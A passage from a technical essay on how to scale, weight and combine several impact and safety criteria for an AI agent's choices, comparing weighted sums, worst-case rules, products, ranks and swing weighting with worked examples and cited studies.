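| Worst-case rule | the same increasing transformation of all criteria | which level of one criterion is as bad as a given level of another |
| Product | a separate factor for each criterion | a natural zero for each criterion, which no score reaches |
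| Ranks | a separate increasing transformation of each criterion | nothing |

### Sums need comparable units

If a designer multiplies every criterion by the same positive number a and adds a separate constant b_j to each, the sum for an action becomes

Σ_j (a g_j + b_j) = a Σ_j g_j + Σ_j b_j

The factor and the added constant are the same for every action, so they don't change the ranking. Multiplying each criterion by a different factor can change the ranking, as the three sets of units did in the running example.

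Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, gives an example with Dutch data from 1980 and 1985. Sulfur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The average of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have decreased. If phosphorus is measured in a unit a tenth as large, the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650.

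We can sometimes use scientific knowledge to choose the weights for adding quantities in different units. Phosphorus and nitrogen both over-fertilize water, and a kiloton of phosphorus has about ten times the effect of a kiloton of nitrogen, so it makes sense to add them with weights of 10 and 1. We can't choose weights for nats and squared euros this way because they have no such shared effect.

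Conversely, Welsch reports that if the units are comparable but each criterion's zero is arbitrary, a weighted sum is the only continuous rule that passes the test and never counts an improvement as a deterioration.

### Worst-case rules need comparable levels

A worst-case rule picks the action whose highest score is lowest. The table applies it to the running example with the earlier normalizers of 1 nat, 25 squared euros and 0.1 points of auxiliary reward.

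| Action | Disordering potential | Variance | Change in attainable utility | Sum | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.16 | 3.00 | 5.16 | 3.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.36 | 2.00 | 3.36 | 2.00 |
| C | 3.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 3.74 | 3.00 |

B wins under both rules. If the designer takes the square root of every score, the sums become 3.55, 3.01 and 2.93, so C has the lowest sum. B still wins under the worst-case rule, because taking square roots doesn't change the order of the scores.

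Moving a single zero point has the opposite effect: it can change which option wins under the worst-case rule, but not which has the lowest sum. If the designer considers 1.5 nats normal and counts disordering potential from there, every sum falls by 1.5 and B still has the lowest. But C's worst score falls from 3 to 1.5, while B's stays at 2 because it comes from attainable utility, so C wins under the worst-case rule. A designer who uses this rule must therefore be able to say, for example, that 2 nats are as bad as a change of 0.2 points.

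Range normalization over the available actions is a poor way to supply those levels. A is the worst of the three actions on attainable utility, B on variance and C on disordering potential, so each has a worst score of 1 and the worst-case rule ranks them equally. The rule also uses only an action's highest score, so it ranks an action with scores of 3, 3 and 3 the same as one with 3, 0 and 0.

### Products need a zero that no score reaches

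Changing a criterion's unit multiplies every action's product by the same factor, so it can't affect which product is lowest. The products for A, B and C are 2.4, 1.8 and 0.9 in the original units, and C's is also the lowest in any other units. In the Dutch example, the geometric mean of the two pollutants falls by 1.8% whichever unit the analyst uses for phosphorus.

The softmin rule should use the logarithm of the product, because a change of unit then only adds the same constant to every action's loss. At β = 1, the agent picks C with probability 53% in any units. If the rule used the product itself, the agent's randomness would depend on the units again.

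When criteria are multiplied, halving one makes up for doubling another, so the exchange rate between them depends on their current scores. Near A's scores, the agent would accept about 2 more squared euros to avoid one nat, and near B's, about 9. Exponents replace weights and have no units. Choosing equal exponents is still a judgment, because it treats doubling the variance as equivalent to doubling the disordering potential. A designer who used the standard deviation instead of the variance would unknowingly halve the exponent on scatter.

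The product rule is unsuitable for most safety criteria because their scores can be zero. The no-op has a change in attainable utility of zero by definition, so its product is zero. The rule would choose it even if it had a disordering potential of 20 nats and a variance of 500 squared euros. An action whose Total is certain has zero variance, so the rule would also choose that action regardless of its other scores. The designer could add a small constant to each score, but that constant has the criterion's unit, and its size would influence the choice.

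Welsch calls the geometric mean more prudent than the arithmetic mean because it limits how far one variable can substitute for another. That is right for quantities where more is better, such as water quality, since a value near zero makes the product small. For harms, the geometric mean is the less prudent of the two. If two pollutants both stand at 10 and one rises to 1,000, cutting the other to 0.1 leaves the product unchanged, but no cut to the other could bring the sum back to 20.

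The product also fails for criteria without a natural zero. Some water-quality indices combine temperature with pollutant loads, and Welsch reports that under the only rule that passes the test in this case, one variable alone determines the result. An agent that combined the level of attainable utility with the variance would face the same problem, unless somebody supplied an exchange rate between the two.

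### Ranks need no comparison and lose the magnitudes

Like a strict order of criteria, ranks are immune to any change of scale. In the running example they give no answer.

| Action | Rank on disordering potential | Rank on variance | Rank on attainable utility | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

A majority vote on each pair of actions only reproduces the earlier cycle, in which B beats A, A beats C and C beats B. Welsch gives a similar example with three pollutants measured in three successive years. By majority, the second year is worse than the first and the third is worse than the second, yet the third is better than the first. An agent that judged its effects by comparing each state only with the one before could report steady decline even though the last state was better than the first by the same rule.

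An inferior action can break the tie in the sum of ranks. Suppose the agent finds an action F with 3.5 nats, 7 squared euros and 0.10 points, which is worse than C on every criterion. The sums of ranks become 7 for A, 8 for B, 6 for C and 9 for F, so C wins. A slightly inferior copy of A would make A win instead, and one of B would make B win. So the choice depends on which near-duplicates the engineer happened to list.

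Ranks also don't show how large a difference is, so they can obscure a disaster. If A changed attainable utility by 300 points instead of 0.30, it would still rank third, and its ranks would still sum to 6.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that these difficulties affect every method based on rankings alone. His theorem concerns voters who each rank at least three options, but it applies equally well to criteria that each rank actions. No rule can turn the criteria's rankings into one consistent overall ranking and also meet four conditions:

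- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every criterion ranks one action above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two actions depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always decides.

The sum of ranks violates the third condition, as F showed. Majority voting over pairs meets all four conditions, but it produces cycles instead of a consistent ranking. A strict order of criteria violates the last condition because the first criterion determines the ranking of any two actions it distinguishes.

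The first condition may be too strong for criteria, because their rankings can vary less freely than voters' rankings. Two measures of disruption, for example, may agree so often that the combinations of rankings that cause trouble never occur. A designer who relies on this would have to show that such combinations can't arise, since three ordinary-looking actions were enough to produce a cycle in the running example.

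Another option is to give up the overall ranking, which an agent that acts at random doesn't strictly need. The agent could pick one criterion at random and take the action that ranks first on it. This requires no comparison between criteria, and an inferior action such as F would never affect the result. In the running example, each action would have a one-third probability of being chosen. But the agent would ignore the other two criteria in every draw, so a third of the time it could pick an action that is catastrophic on both.

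The standard reply to Arrow comes from Amartya Sen and later writers on social choice, who asked what becomes possible when the rule may use more than rankings. Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even when the rule can use the size of differences within each person's scale, unless it can also compare one person's scale with another's. So a rule for combining criteria needs more than the fact that A lies halfway between B and C in nats.

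Sen's result explains why adding the inferior action D could reverse the choice between A and C under range normalization over the available actions. That method uses only differences within each criterion, gives a consistent ranking of any list of actions, respects unanimity and has no dictator, so it had to violate the third condition. Fixed bounds avoid the reversal because they specify how the criteria compare.

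Comparability removes the impossibility. Comparable units allow a weighted sum, and comparable levels allow a worst-case rule. It is controversial whether comparisons of well-being between people have any factual basis. A designer can decide how criteria compare, but then has to defend that decision.

Some combining rules are unavailable even with full comparability. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that when differences and levels are both comparable, the feasible rules must still ignore a range of distributional issues. For example, a designer might want to add up the squares of the harm scores and prefer the lower total, so that large harms count disproportionately. Harms of 2 and 2 total 8, so they are preferred to harms of 0 and 3, which total 9. If every scale's zero point moves 10 units lower, the same harms become 12 and 12, which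 total 288, and 10 and 13, which total 269, so the preference reverses. Because the ranking depends on where zero is set, a rule that becomes stricter near disaster needs scales that fix the level at which disaster occurs.

### A production function for safety

Heitzig's SatisfIA project suggests such a rule, which it borrows from the economics of production. Each loss L_i lies between 0 and 1, the weights b_i are positive and sum to 1, and the combined loss is

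L = 1 − (Σ_i b_i (1 − L_i)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The term 1 − L_i is the safety that remains on criterion i, so losses of 0.2 and 0.8 on two criteria leave 0.8 and 0.2. The parameter ρ controls how well safety on one criterion can replace safety on another.

| ρ | Combined remaining safety | L | Importance of the larger loss relative to the smaller, at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
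| 0 (in the limit) | √(0.8 · 0.2) = 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| −1 | 2/(1/0.8 + 1/0.2) = 0.32 | 0.68 | 16 |
| −∞ (in the limit) | the smaller value, 0.2 | 0.8 | only the larger loss counts |

The last column is ((1 − L_i)/(1 − L_j))^(ρ−1), where L_i is the larger loss. At ρ = 1 the rule is an ordinary average, which allows unlimited trade-offs. At ρ = −1, reducing the smaller loss from 0.2 to zero would lower L only from 0.68 to 0.67. When ρ is zero or less and any loss reaches 1, L is also 1, and reducing the other losses cannot lower it.

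Limiting trade-offs makes the endpoints of the scales more important, because a loss of 1 has to be equally serious on every criterion. Suppose the loss of 0.8 stands for an entropy of 8 nats out of a maximum of 10, and the loss of 0.2 for 20 squared euros out of 100. If the designer lowers the maximum entropy to 8.5 nats, the first loss rises to 0.94.

| | L with a maximum of 10 nats | L with a maximum of 8.5 nats | Squared euros accepted to avoid one nat, before and after |
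|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 10 and 12 |
| ρ = −1 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 160 and 2,176 |

The new endpoint changes the exchange rate by 18% under the average and almost fourteenfold under the stricter rule. A designer who chooses a negative ρ to be cautious therefore needs much better reasons for the endpoints. Range normalization over the available actions can't be used with a negative ρ, because it gives the worst action on each criterion a loss of 1, so A, B and C would all have a combined loss of 1.

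### Experiments with nonlinear sums

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested whether a nonlinear sum copes better with arbitrary scales. Their agents had one reward for the task and another, usually a penalty, for their impact on the surroundings. The tests used four gridworlds from earlier work by Peter Vamplew and colleagues:

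- **BreakableBottles:** the agent delivers bottles and may drop one if it carries two. A dropped bottle breaks.
- **UnbreakableBottles:** the task is the same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- **Sokoban:** the agent must push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it gets stuck, or to the side, which takes more steps.
- **Doors:** the agent can take a long corridor or go through doors, which it should close behind it.

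The rule that did best overall, which they call SFELLA, transforms the agent's expected return x on each objective before adding. Higher is better here:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) for x > 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

Under SFELLA, gains grow logarithmically and losses exponentially. To make up for a loss of 1 on one objective, the agent needs a gain of 4.6 on the other, and for a loss of 2 it needs 594. If the designer doubles both scales, a former loss of 1 becomes 2, and the gain that offsets it rises from 4.6 to 297 in the old units. Doubling both scales doesn't change the trade-offs under a plain sum. SFELLA therefore needs a fixed zero and a fixed unit for every objective, which is more than a sum requires.

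Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with a plain sum and with Vamplew's method, which first brings the impact objective up to a threshold and then maximizes the task reward. They trained each agent in 100 runs of 5,000 episodes with the original rewards, then again with one of the two rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. The table gives average performance during training, on a score that combines both objectives.

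| Task | Scale | Plain sum | SFELLA | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | original | 1.48 | 6.54 | 1.81 |
| BreakableBottles | impact × 100 | 6.05 | −3.49 | −0.48 |
| BreakableBottles | task × 0.01 | 6.01 | 5.51 | 1.96 |
| Sokoban | original | −14.97 | −10.29 | 10.76 |
| Sokoban | impact × 100 | 10.86 | 3.76 | 10.49 |
| Sokoban | task × 0.01 | 10.82 | 10.86 | 10.77 |

SFELLA had a clear advantage in BreakableBottles at the original scale and kept it when the task reward became 100 times as large (6.40 against 1.35 for the plain sum). In Sokoban, SFELLA failed at the original scale, while the threshold method did well. But the threshold method failed when the impact penalty shrank to a tenth or a hundredth of its original size, presumably because its threshold was still in the old unit. After training, the best of the new rules and the threshold method performed almost equally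 well.

The results also confirm that the plain sum depends only on the ratio between the objectives' scales, while SFELLA depends on their absolute sizes too. Multiplying the impact penalty by 100 and dividing the task reward by 100 give the two objectives the same ratio. The plain sum performs almost identically in both cases, but SFELLA's scores in BreakableBottles are −3.49 and 5.51. Smith and colleagues acknowledge designing their functions for inputs mostly between −3 and 3, while returns in these gridworlds vary much more. They suggest rescaling each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1, without shifting it, which would preserve the zero that SFELLA relies on.

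The timing of the transformation also matters. In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues transformed each reward as it arrived, and SFELLA lost its advantage in BreakableBottles. Ten losses of 0.5 add up to −6.5 if the agent transforms them one at a time, but a single loss of 5 becomes −147. So with this method, the trade-off depends on how finely the designer divides time into steps.

The choice of rule can also make little difference. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained language models on a dozen scores combined by sums, worst-case rules and products, and could not distinguish the differences between the results from noise.

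### Smoothing the worst-case rule

A worst-case rule can choose compromises that no weighted sum would. Suppose three actions have harm scores of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) on two criteria. With weights w and 1 − w, the third action always has a sum of 0.6, while one of the others has at most 0.5, so no weights favor the compromise. The worst-case rule chooses it because its highest score is 0.6, while the others each reach 1. Tossing a coin between the first two actions would reduce the average harm to 0.5 on each criterion, but it would always cause one of the two harms in full.

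The drawback is that the maximum has a kink wherever a different criterion becomes the worst, which slows down learning methods that follow gradients. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, replace the maximum with

μ log Σ_j exp( λ_j (g_j − z_j) / μ )

Here λ_j is a weight and z_j is the ideal value of criterion j. The result exceeds the true worst weighted score by at most μ log m for m criteria, which is about 0.11 for three criteria and μ = 0.1. For a convex problem, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best value grows like 1/ε² with the exact maximum and like 1/ε with a suitably smoothed version.

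As μ grows, the rule approaches a weighted sum and depends less on comparable levels. At intermediate values of μ, it requires comparable units and levels, and μ must be in the same unit as the weighted scores.

Murillo-González and colleagues used this rule for their searching robot and observed the transition. With μ = 0.01, the hypervolume was 0.125, close to the exact worst-case rule's 0.122. With μ = 10, it was about 0.20, similar to the weighted sum's. The exact worst-case rule did worse than the sum, probably because the agent learned from only one objective at a time.

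Their own method starts with a large μ and lowers it during training, but raises it again when too many pairs of objectives pull the policy in opposing directions. It reached a hypervolume of 0.291, barely above the 0.290 from the best fixed value, μ = 5. A version that lowered μ on schedule without reacting to conflicts reached 0.295.

### The transformation in the human-power metric

The same formula follows from a principled argument in Heitzig and Potham's work on human power. They measure each person's power in bits and have to combine the results for many people. Instead of adding the bits, Heitzig and Potham first transform each person's power W:

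f(W) = −2^(−ξW), with ξ > 0

In 2025 they justified this mainly by its consequences. The function flattens as W grows, so moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total. With ξ = 1, it also protects a person's last binary choice. If two people have one bit each, the total is −½ − ½ = −1. If one of them drops to zero bits, that person contributes −1 and the other's contribution stays below zero, so no gain in the other's power can bring the total back to −1.

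In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham derive the function from axioms. One axiom makes the total depend on a sum of separately transformed values. Another requires that the ranking of situations stay the same when a delay, for example, discounts everyone's chances of reaching their goals by the same factor. Because power is a logarithm, such a discount subtracts the same number of bits from everyone's power. Only linear and exponential functions preserve the ranking of sums under every such shift. A further axiom, either aversion to inequality or a limit on trade-offs, rules out the linear functions.

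Heitzig and Potham also calculate how strong the protection is. Gains to k other people who have one bit each can't make up for taking away one person's last bit if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. The protection therefore holds against gains to one other person at ξ = 1 and to three at ξ = 2, while protection against gains to a million people requires ξ ≈ 20. They concede that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

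The argument carries over to safety criteria if a designer accepts that adding the same amount to every normalized score should not change the choice. The agent would then minimize Σ_j 2^(ξ g_j). This ranks actions exactly as the smoothed worst-case rule does with equal weights and μ = 1/(ξ ln 2). With ξ = 1, if two criteria have equal scores and one worsens by one unit, no improvement in the other can compensate.

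This rule still needs comparable levels. With the normalizers of 1 nat, 25 squared euros and 0.1 points, the sums are 13.1 for A, 7.3 for B and 10.6 for C, so B wins with the lowest sum. If the designer sets the zero point for disordering potential at 1.5 nats, the sums become 10.5, 6.0 and 5.4, and C wins.

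## Choosing the weights once the criteria are scaled

Scaling removes the criteria's units, but someone still has to choose the weights for a weighted sum. Decision analysts usually do this by swing weighting. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described the method's central question in 1976, and Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards covered the method in a 1986 textbook.

### What a swing weight measures

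The designer imagines an action at the worst level on every criterion and decides which criterion to move to its best level first. The step from worst to best is that criterion's swing. Participants then usually give the swing that matters most 100 points and compare every other swing with it, so one that matters half as much gets 50. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), describes this method.

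In the running example, the worst levels among A, B and C are 3 nats, 9 squared euros and 0.30 points of auxiliary reward, and the best are 1 nat, 4 squared euros and 0.05 points. Suppose the designer would first improve attainable utility from its worst level to its best, and thinks the other two swings each matter half as much. The first swing then gets 100 points and the others get 50 each. Dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.5 for attainable utility and 0.25 for each of the other criteria. With these weights, the range-normalized scores total 0.625 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.35 for C, so C, which has the lowest total, is the best option.

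Dividing each swing's weight by the criterion's range converts it back into a weight per unit, which is 25 per nat, 10 per squared euro and 400 per point. The designer's judgments therefore imply that one nat is as bad as 2.5 squared euros or 0.0625 points.

A criterion's weight depends on the range its scale covers, so the question "How important is this criterion?" has no single answer unless it states that range. *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, 1978) gives the example of someone choosing an apartment who values a $20 cut in rent as much as living 10 miles closer to work. If $20 is a tenth of the range of rents and 10 miles is half the range of distances, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If all the apartments are instead between 5 and 15 miles from work, 10 miles is the whole range, and rent needs ten times the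 weight, even though the person's preferences are the same.

*Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) says that importance weights have no mathematical definition. Edwards devised a popular method based on importance in the 1970s. In a 1994 passage the paper quotes, he and Hutton Barron called that method "not intellectually acceptable" because it ignored ranges.

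Swing weights can look wrong for safety criteria. In an example from the British guidance, a family buying a car cares a lot about safety, but if all the cars on its list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight. Monat objects to this wording because safety remains vital to the buyer and only the small differences are unimportant. The distinction matters for an agent that makes many decisions, because a low weight derived from harmless actions would be dangerous if the agent kept using it when one of its options was destructive. The weights per unit don't have this problem because they stay the same when the range changes.

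### Repairing the reversal

Range normalization with equal weights switched the choice from C to A when the agent discovered the inferior action D. Swing weights prevent this switch. D widens the range of attainable utility from 0.25 points to 1 point, and if every point is equally bad, a swing four times as large matters four times as much. The judgments therefore become 50, 50 and 400, which give weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

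| Action | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| D | – | 1.00 |

The order of A, B and C is unchanged. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt derive the general rule. If one criterion's range becomes T times as wide, its weight w should become

w′ = T·w / (T·w + 1 − w)

With T = 4 and w = 0.5, this gives 0.8. The adjusted weights cancel the effect of the wider range on the ranking.

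The wider range can still affect how random the agent is. The scores of A, B and C all fell by a factor of 2.5 because the weights have to sum to 1, so at β = 1 the softmin rule's odds of choosing C over A fall from 1.32 to 1.12. A designer can avoid this by using weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 before D appears and 0.5, 0.5 and 4 afterward, without normalizing them, which keeps the differences between the three actions' scores the same.

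### Do people adjust their weights?

A program can apply this rule exactly. When people reconsider their weights after a range changes, most adjust them too little, and some don't adjust them at all.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked 24 psychology students to weigh six attributes of apartments and six of sites for natural gas plants, then changed the range of one attribute, for example by lowering the highest number of break-ins per year from 20 to 15, and asked again. Four students could not follow the instructions, and the other 20 failed to adjust their weights properly, although the instructions told them to take ranges into account. Changing a range by about a quarter calls for only a small adjustment, which would be hard to detect among so few people. But a second experiment doubled the range of one of two attributes of a car and asked directly whether the weights should change,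 and most participants said no. The researchers suggest that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to revise their weights when the list of options changes.

Later studies measured how far people adjust. The range sensitivity index compares the actual adjustment with the correct one:

RSI = (o_new − o_old) / (o_correct − o_old)

Here o is a criterion's weight divided by the combined weight of all the others. The index is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they fully adjust their weights to it. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted too little with both methods tested. Monat reports index values between 0.17 and 0.75 for their study, with a mean of 0.34, and the same mean for a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler.

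*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking people for weights in two experiments. One task concerned jobs with starting salaries between $25,000 and $35,000 and either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 days of vacation. When people rated importance, doubling the range of vacation days made almost no difference to the weights. The weights responded more to the range when people used swing weights or made direct trade-offs by changing one end of a range until both ranges mattered equally. The table takes the index values that Monat lists and applies them to the running example, where the swing for attainable utility should rise from 100 to 400 when D appears.

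| Method | RSI | Swing after D appears | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings (Fischer) | 0.12 | 136 | A |
| Average of von Nitzsch and Weber's results | 0.34 | 202 | C |
| Swing weights (Fischer) | 0.62 | 286 | C |
| Direct trade-offs (Fischer) | 0.63 to 0.78 | 289 to 334 | C |

The reversal returns whenever the index is below about 0.27. Swing weights are good enough here, but not always. In one of Monat's examples, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Even with an index of 0.62, the cheapest car scores 5.07 and the most expensive scores 4.94, although the most expensive is better in every other respect. Monat produced this error deliberately by putting a heavy weight on a criterion that barely distinguishes the options. Safety designers could easily make the same error if they gave their most serious criterion a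 heavy weight and the agent then had to choose among nearly harmless actions.

*An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* later confirmed the difference between methods. Swing weights and trade-offs were significantly more sensitive to ranges than direct ratings or the analytic hierarchy process, which builds weights from pairwise comparisons. The results fit Fischer's explanation that people take ranges into account when a method makes them compare amounts of one thing with amounts of another. Understanding the theory may not be enough, since Parnell and Trainor report that their students say they understand swing weights but then go back to judging importance.

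### Fixed scales or consistency checks

Monat's remedy is to let people rate importance, but on a fixed scale whose ends they choose from experience, such as an excellent and a terrible price for a family car. He compared this with swing weights on 42 students and staff at his institute. Swing weights produced a questionable ranking for six of them, placing one car above another that cost $100 more and was at least as good in every other way. Fixed scales produced this ranking for none. In a similar test with televisions, swing weights produced the questionable ranking for 23% of participants and fixed scales for none, but a test with electric guitars showed little difference between the methods.

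Monat designed the tests around cases where swing weights were likely to fail, so the tests don't show how often swing weights fail in general. The fixed scales also varied widely from person to person. The "terrible" price for a car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and the lowest was below the price of every car in the test. When participants knew little about a product, they mostly based the ends of the scale on what they imagined must exist. Few designers know from experience how many nats would be terrible, so their scales would probably be guesses too.

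Insensitivity to range also casts doubt on a designer's first answer, even if a program handles every later change correctly. At an index of 0.34, a designer who gives a weight of 100 to a swing of 0.25 points of auxiliary reward would give a weight of only 202 to a swing of 1 point. The first answer implies a weight of 400 per point of reward, and the second implies 202. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes a similar problem with risks to life. In a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips, people would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that prevented three times as many injuries.

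A simple precaution is to ask the designer about both ranges, show them the contradiction and have them resolve it. Keeney and Raiffa recommend such checks and argue that people are usually unsure enough of some answers to change them without violating any strong conviction. Baron reports that in his own research on health, people did not seriously object to making their answers consistent, and that different ways of measuring the same preference then agreed better.

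### Learning weights from comparisons of behavior

A designer who can't say how bad a nat is may still be able to say which of two recorded runs of the agent looks better. MORAL, the method of Peschl and colleagues, learns the weights from such choices. It assumes that a person prefers run i to run j with probability

P(i over j) = exp(w·r_i) / (exp(w·r_i) + exp(w·r_j))

where r_i lists the run's total on each reward function, w lists the weights, and w·r_i is the weighted sum. At first, all lists of nonnegative weights with a length of at most 1 are equally probable. After each answer, the method updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and trains the agent for a while with the average weights. It then asks about the pair of runs whose answer it expects to rule out the most weights.

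In one test, an agent on a small grid had to rescue six people and spend any remaining time using a fire extinguisher. It had two rewards, a handwritten one for using the extinguisher and one learned from 50 demonstrations of rescuing people. After 25 comparisons, the agent rescued 5.76 people on average and spent 40 time steps at the extinguisher. A standard method that learns a single reward function from comparisons needed 1,000 to rescue 5.62 people, with only 12 steps at the extinguisher. The standard method had neither the demonstrations nor the handwritten reward, so the test shows that few comparisons are enough when good criteria already exist.

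A program with fixed preferences answered all the questions in these experiments. When Peschl and colleagues replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the agent matched the intended priorities much less closely. But even with 30% random answers, well-chosen questions worked slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

The researchers also tested answers that favored harm. Two experts had avoided vases in their demonstrations, but the program giving the answers always chose the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because no nonnegative weighting of the two learned rewards favored breaking them. This protection depends on every criterion being safe by itself. When the researchers added a handwritten reward that covered deliveries but ignored vases, agents that gave it more weight broke more vases.

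The method still depends on scale when the weights are learned. The running example shows why MORAL scales each learned reward by an expert's return. Suppose two candidate lists of weights are (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which ranks C above A, and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which ranks A above C. If a person prefers C, that answer supports the first list by 1.35 to 1 when the scores are range-normalized, and by 24 to 1 when all those scores are ten times as large. Using larger scores therefore amounts to assuming that the person's answers are more reliable.

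The starting probabilities depend on scale too. Counting money in hundreds of euros changes the prices in the running example to 25 per nat, 100,000 per squared unit of money and 400 per point. This puts almost all the weight on variance, and the method gives such lopsided weights a very low starting probability. It could still learn them, but would need more answers.

In the early 1990s, Beattie and Baron had people rate whole options, and in most of their tests the implied exchange rates didn't depend on the range of options shown. The theory requires this independence, which would favor learning weights from whole runs. But Baron later became more pessimistic because he found that exchange rates depend on the size of the amounts involved. In one experiment, 53 participants would pay about $16 to save an hour of travel when buying a $90 CD player and about $29 when buying a $270 television.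 Weights learned from runs with large amounts at stake may therefore not suit runs with small ones.

### Relaxing the penalty step by step

A third approach starts with a very heavy penalty and relaxes it until the agent does something useful. Turner analyzed this for an agent that picks the plan with the highest value of

u(plan) − I(plan)/R

Here u is the plan's utility, between 0 and 1, and I is its impact. R is an exchange rate, the amount of impact the agent will accept for one unit of utility. When R is tiny, the agent picks a plan with the least possible impact. When R is huge, it simply maximizes utility, which might cause a catastrophe.

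As R grows, the agent switches to a plan with more utility and more impact once R reaches the extra impact divided by the extra utility. Turner illustrates this with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but it pays only $25 more than mowing for three more hours of work, or $8.33 an hour. Someone whose time is worth $10 an hour should therefore mow the lawn. Comparing each job only with doing nothing would wrongly favor the route, because its average pay is above $10 an hour.

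The main result is a condition under which the agent reaches a reasonable plan well before a catastrophic one. Suppose reasonable plans have an impact of at most 1, catastrophes have an impact of at least 10, doing nothing has no impact, and the best reasonable plan has 0.3 more utility than the worst reasonable one.

- A catastrophe scores at most 1 − 10/R, which is below zero until R reaches 10. Doing nothing scores at least zero, so the agent won't choose a catastrophe before then.
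- The best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 − 1/R more than any plan too poor to count as reasonable. Once R exceeds 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3, the agent therefore no longer chooses such poor plans.

When R is between 3.3 and 10, the agent must choose a reasonable plan. The upper end of this interval is three times the lower end, which Turner calls a buffer of 2 because the upper end is 200% larger. If the worst reasonable plan also has a utility of at least 0.4, a tighter calculation raises this ratio from 3 to 4.5. A designer who starts with a low enough R and keeps doubling it can't skip the interval.

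The condition's main attraction is that it requires only rough knowledge of a few quantities. But the buffer is relative, so it doesn't determine a starting value for R. If the designer measures impact in a unit 100 times as large, reasonable plans have an impact of at most 0.01 and catastrophes may have one of only 0.1. The safe interval then runs from 0.033 to 0.1, and an agent that starts at R = 1 could choose a catastrophe on its first try. Turner raises this problem himself and suggests starting with R equal to the impact of making one paperclip and increasing it in steps of that size.

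The bound on utility is just as necessary. If a catastrophe could have a utility of 100 instead of 1, it could become the best plan at R = 0.1 in the original units. The result also assumes that the impact measure assigns catastrophes a high impact, so it does not protect against Armstrong's second machine, whose construction registers as zero impact. It applies only to an agent that always picks the plan with the highest score. Under a softmin rule, a catastrophic plan would have some probability of being chosen at every value of R.

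### Checking how much depends on the weights

Whichever method supplies the weights, the designer can check whether different weights would change the choice. The British guidance makes this check the last step of any analysis. In its example, raising the heaviest weight from 50% to 60% swaps the top two options, which then score 83 and 82.5. For the running example, the table shows how far the weight on each swing could change, with the others fixed, before C would no longer be the best action.

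| Swing | Judged at | C is best when it is | Otherwise the best is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disordering potential | 50 | below 90 | B |
| Variance | 50 | below 187.5 | A |
| Attainable utility | 100 | above 45 | A |

Changing any one weight leaves C in front unless that judgment is wrong by a factor of nearly two, but testing weights one at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. The earlier normalizers of 1 nat, 25 squared euros and 0.1 points, with equal weights, correspond to swings of 80, 8 and 100. C stays in front if the first swing rises from 50 to 80 or the second falls from 50 to 8, but B moves ahead if both change. A designer who found those normalizers plausible and also gave swings of 50, 50 and 100 has made inconsistent judgments, mainly about how bad 5 squared euros are, and should resolve the inconsistency before the agent acts.

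The designer can also try every possible combination of weights. If all combinations of the three swing weights are equally likely, C is best in 39% of them, A in 32% and B in 30%, so without any judgment about the weights, no option is clearly ahead. If the designer is sure only that the swing in attainable utility matters most, C is best in 91% of the remaining combinations and B in the rest. These percentages depend on the ranges, because changing a normalizer changes what "equally likely" means.

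The designer can also check whether the result depends on how the criteria are expressed. With swings of 50, 50 and 100, C stays in front when the designer uses the standard deviation instead of the variance, or counts entropy in equally likely outcomes instead of nats. To test the program, the designer can change the units. Converting euros to cents, nats to bits and auxiliary rewards to a scale 100 times as large should leave every probability exactly the same. If one of them changes, somebody has probably forgotten to convert a weight.

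When people disagree about the weights, Parnell and Trainor record the disagreement and test whether it affects the result. They say it often doesn't. They also place each criterion in a grid by its importance and how much the options vary on it, so that others can see the reasons for its weight. Three experienced analysts needed several hours to define such a grid for a study of about 100 US Army bases.

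### Why the agent should not minimize the combined score

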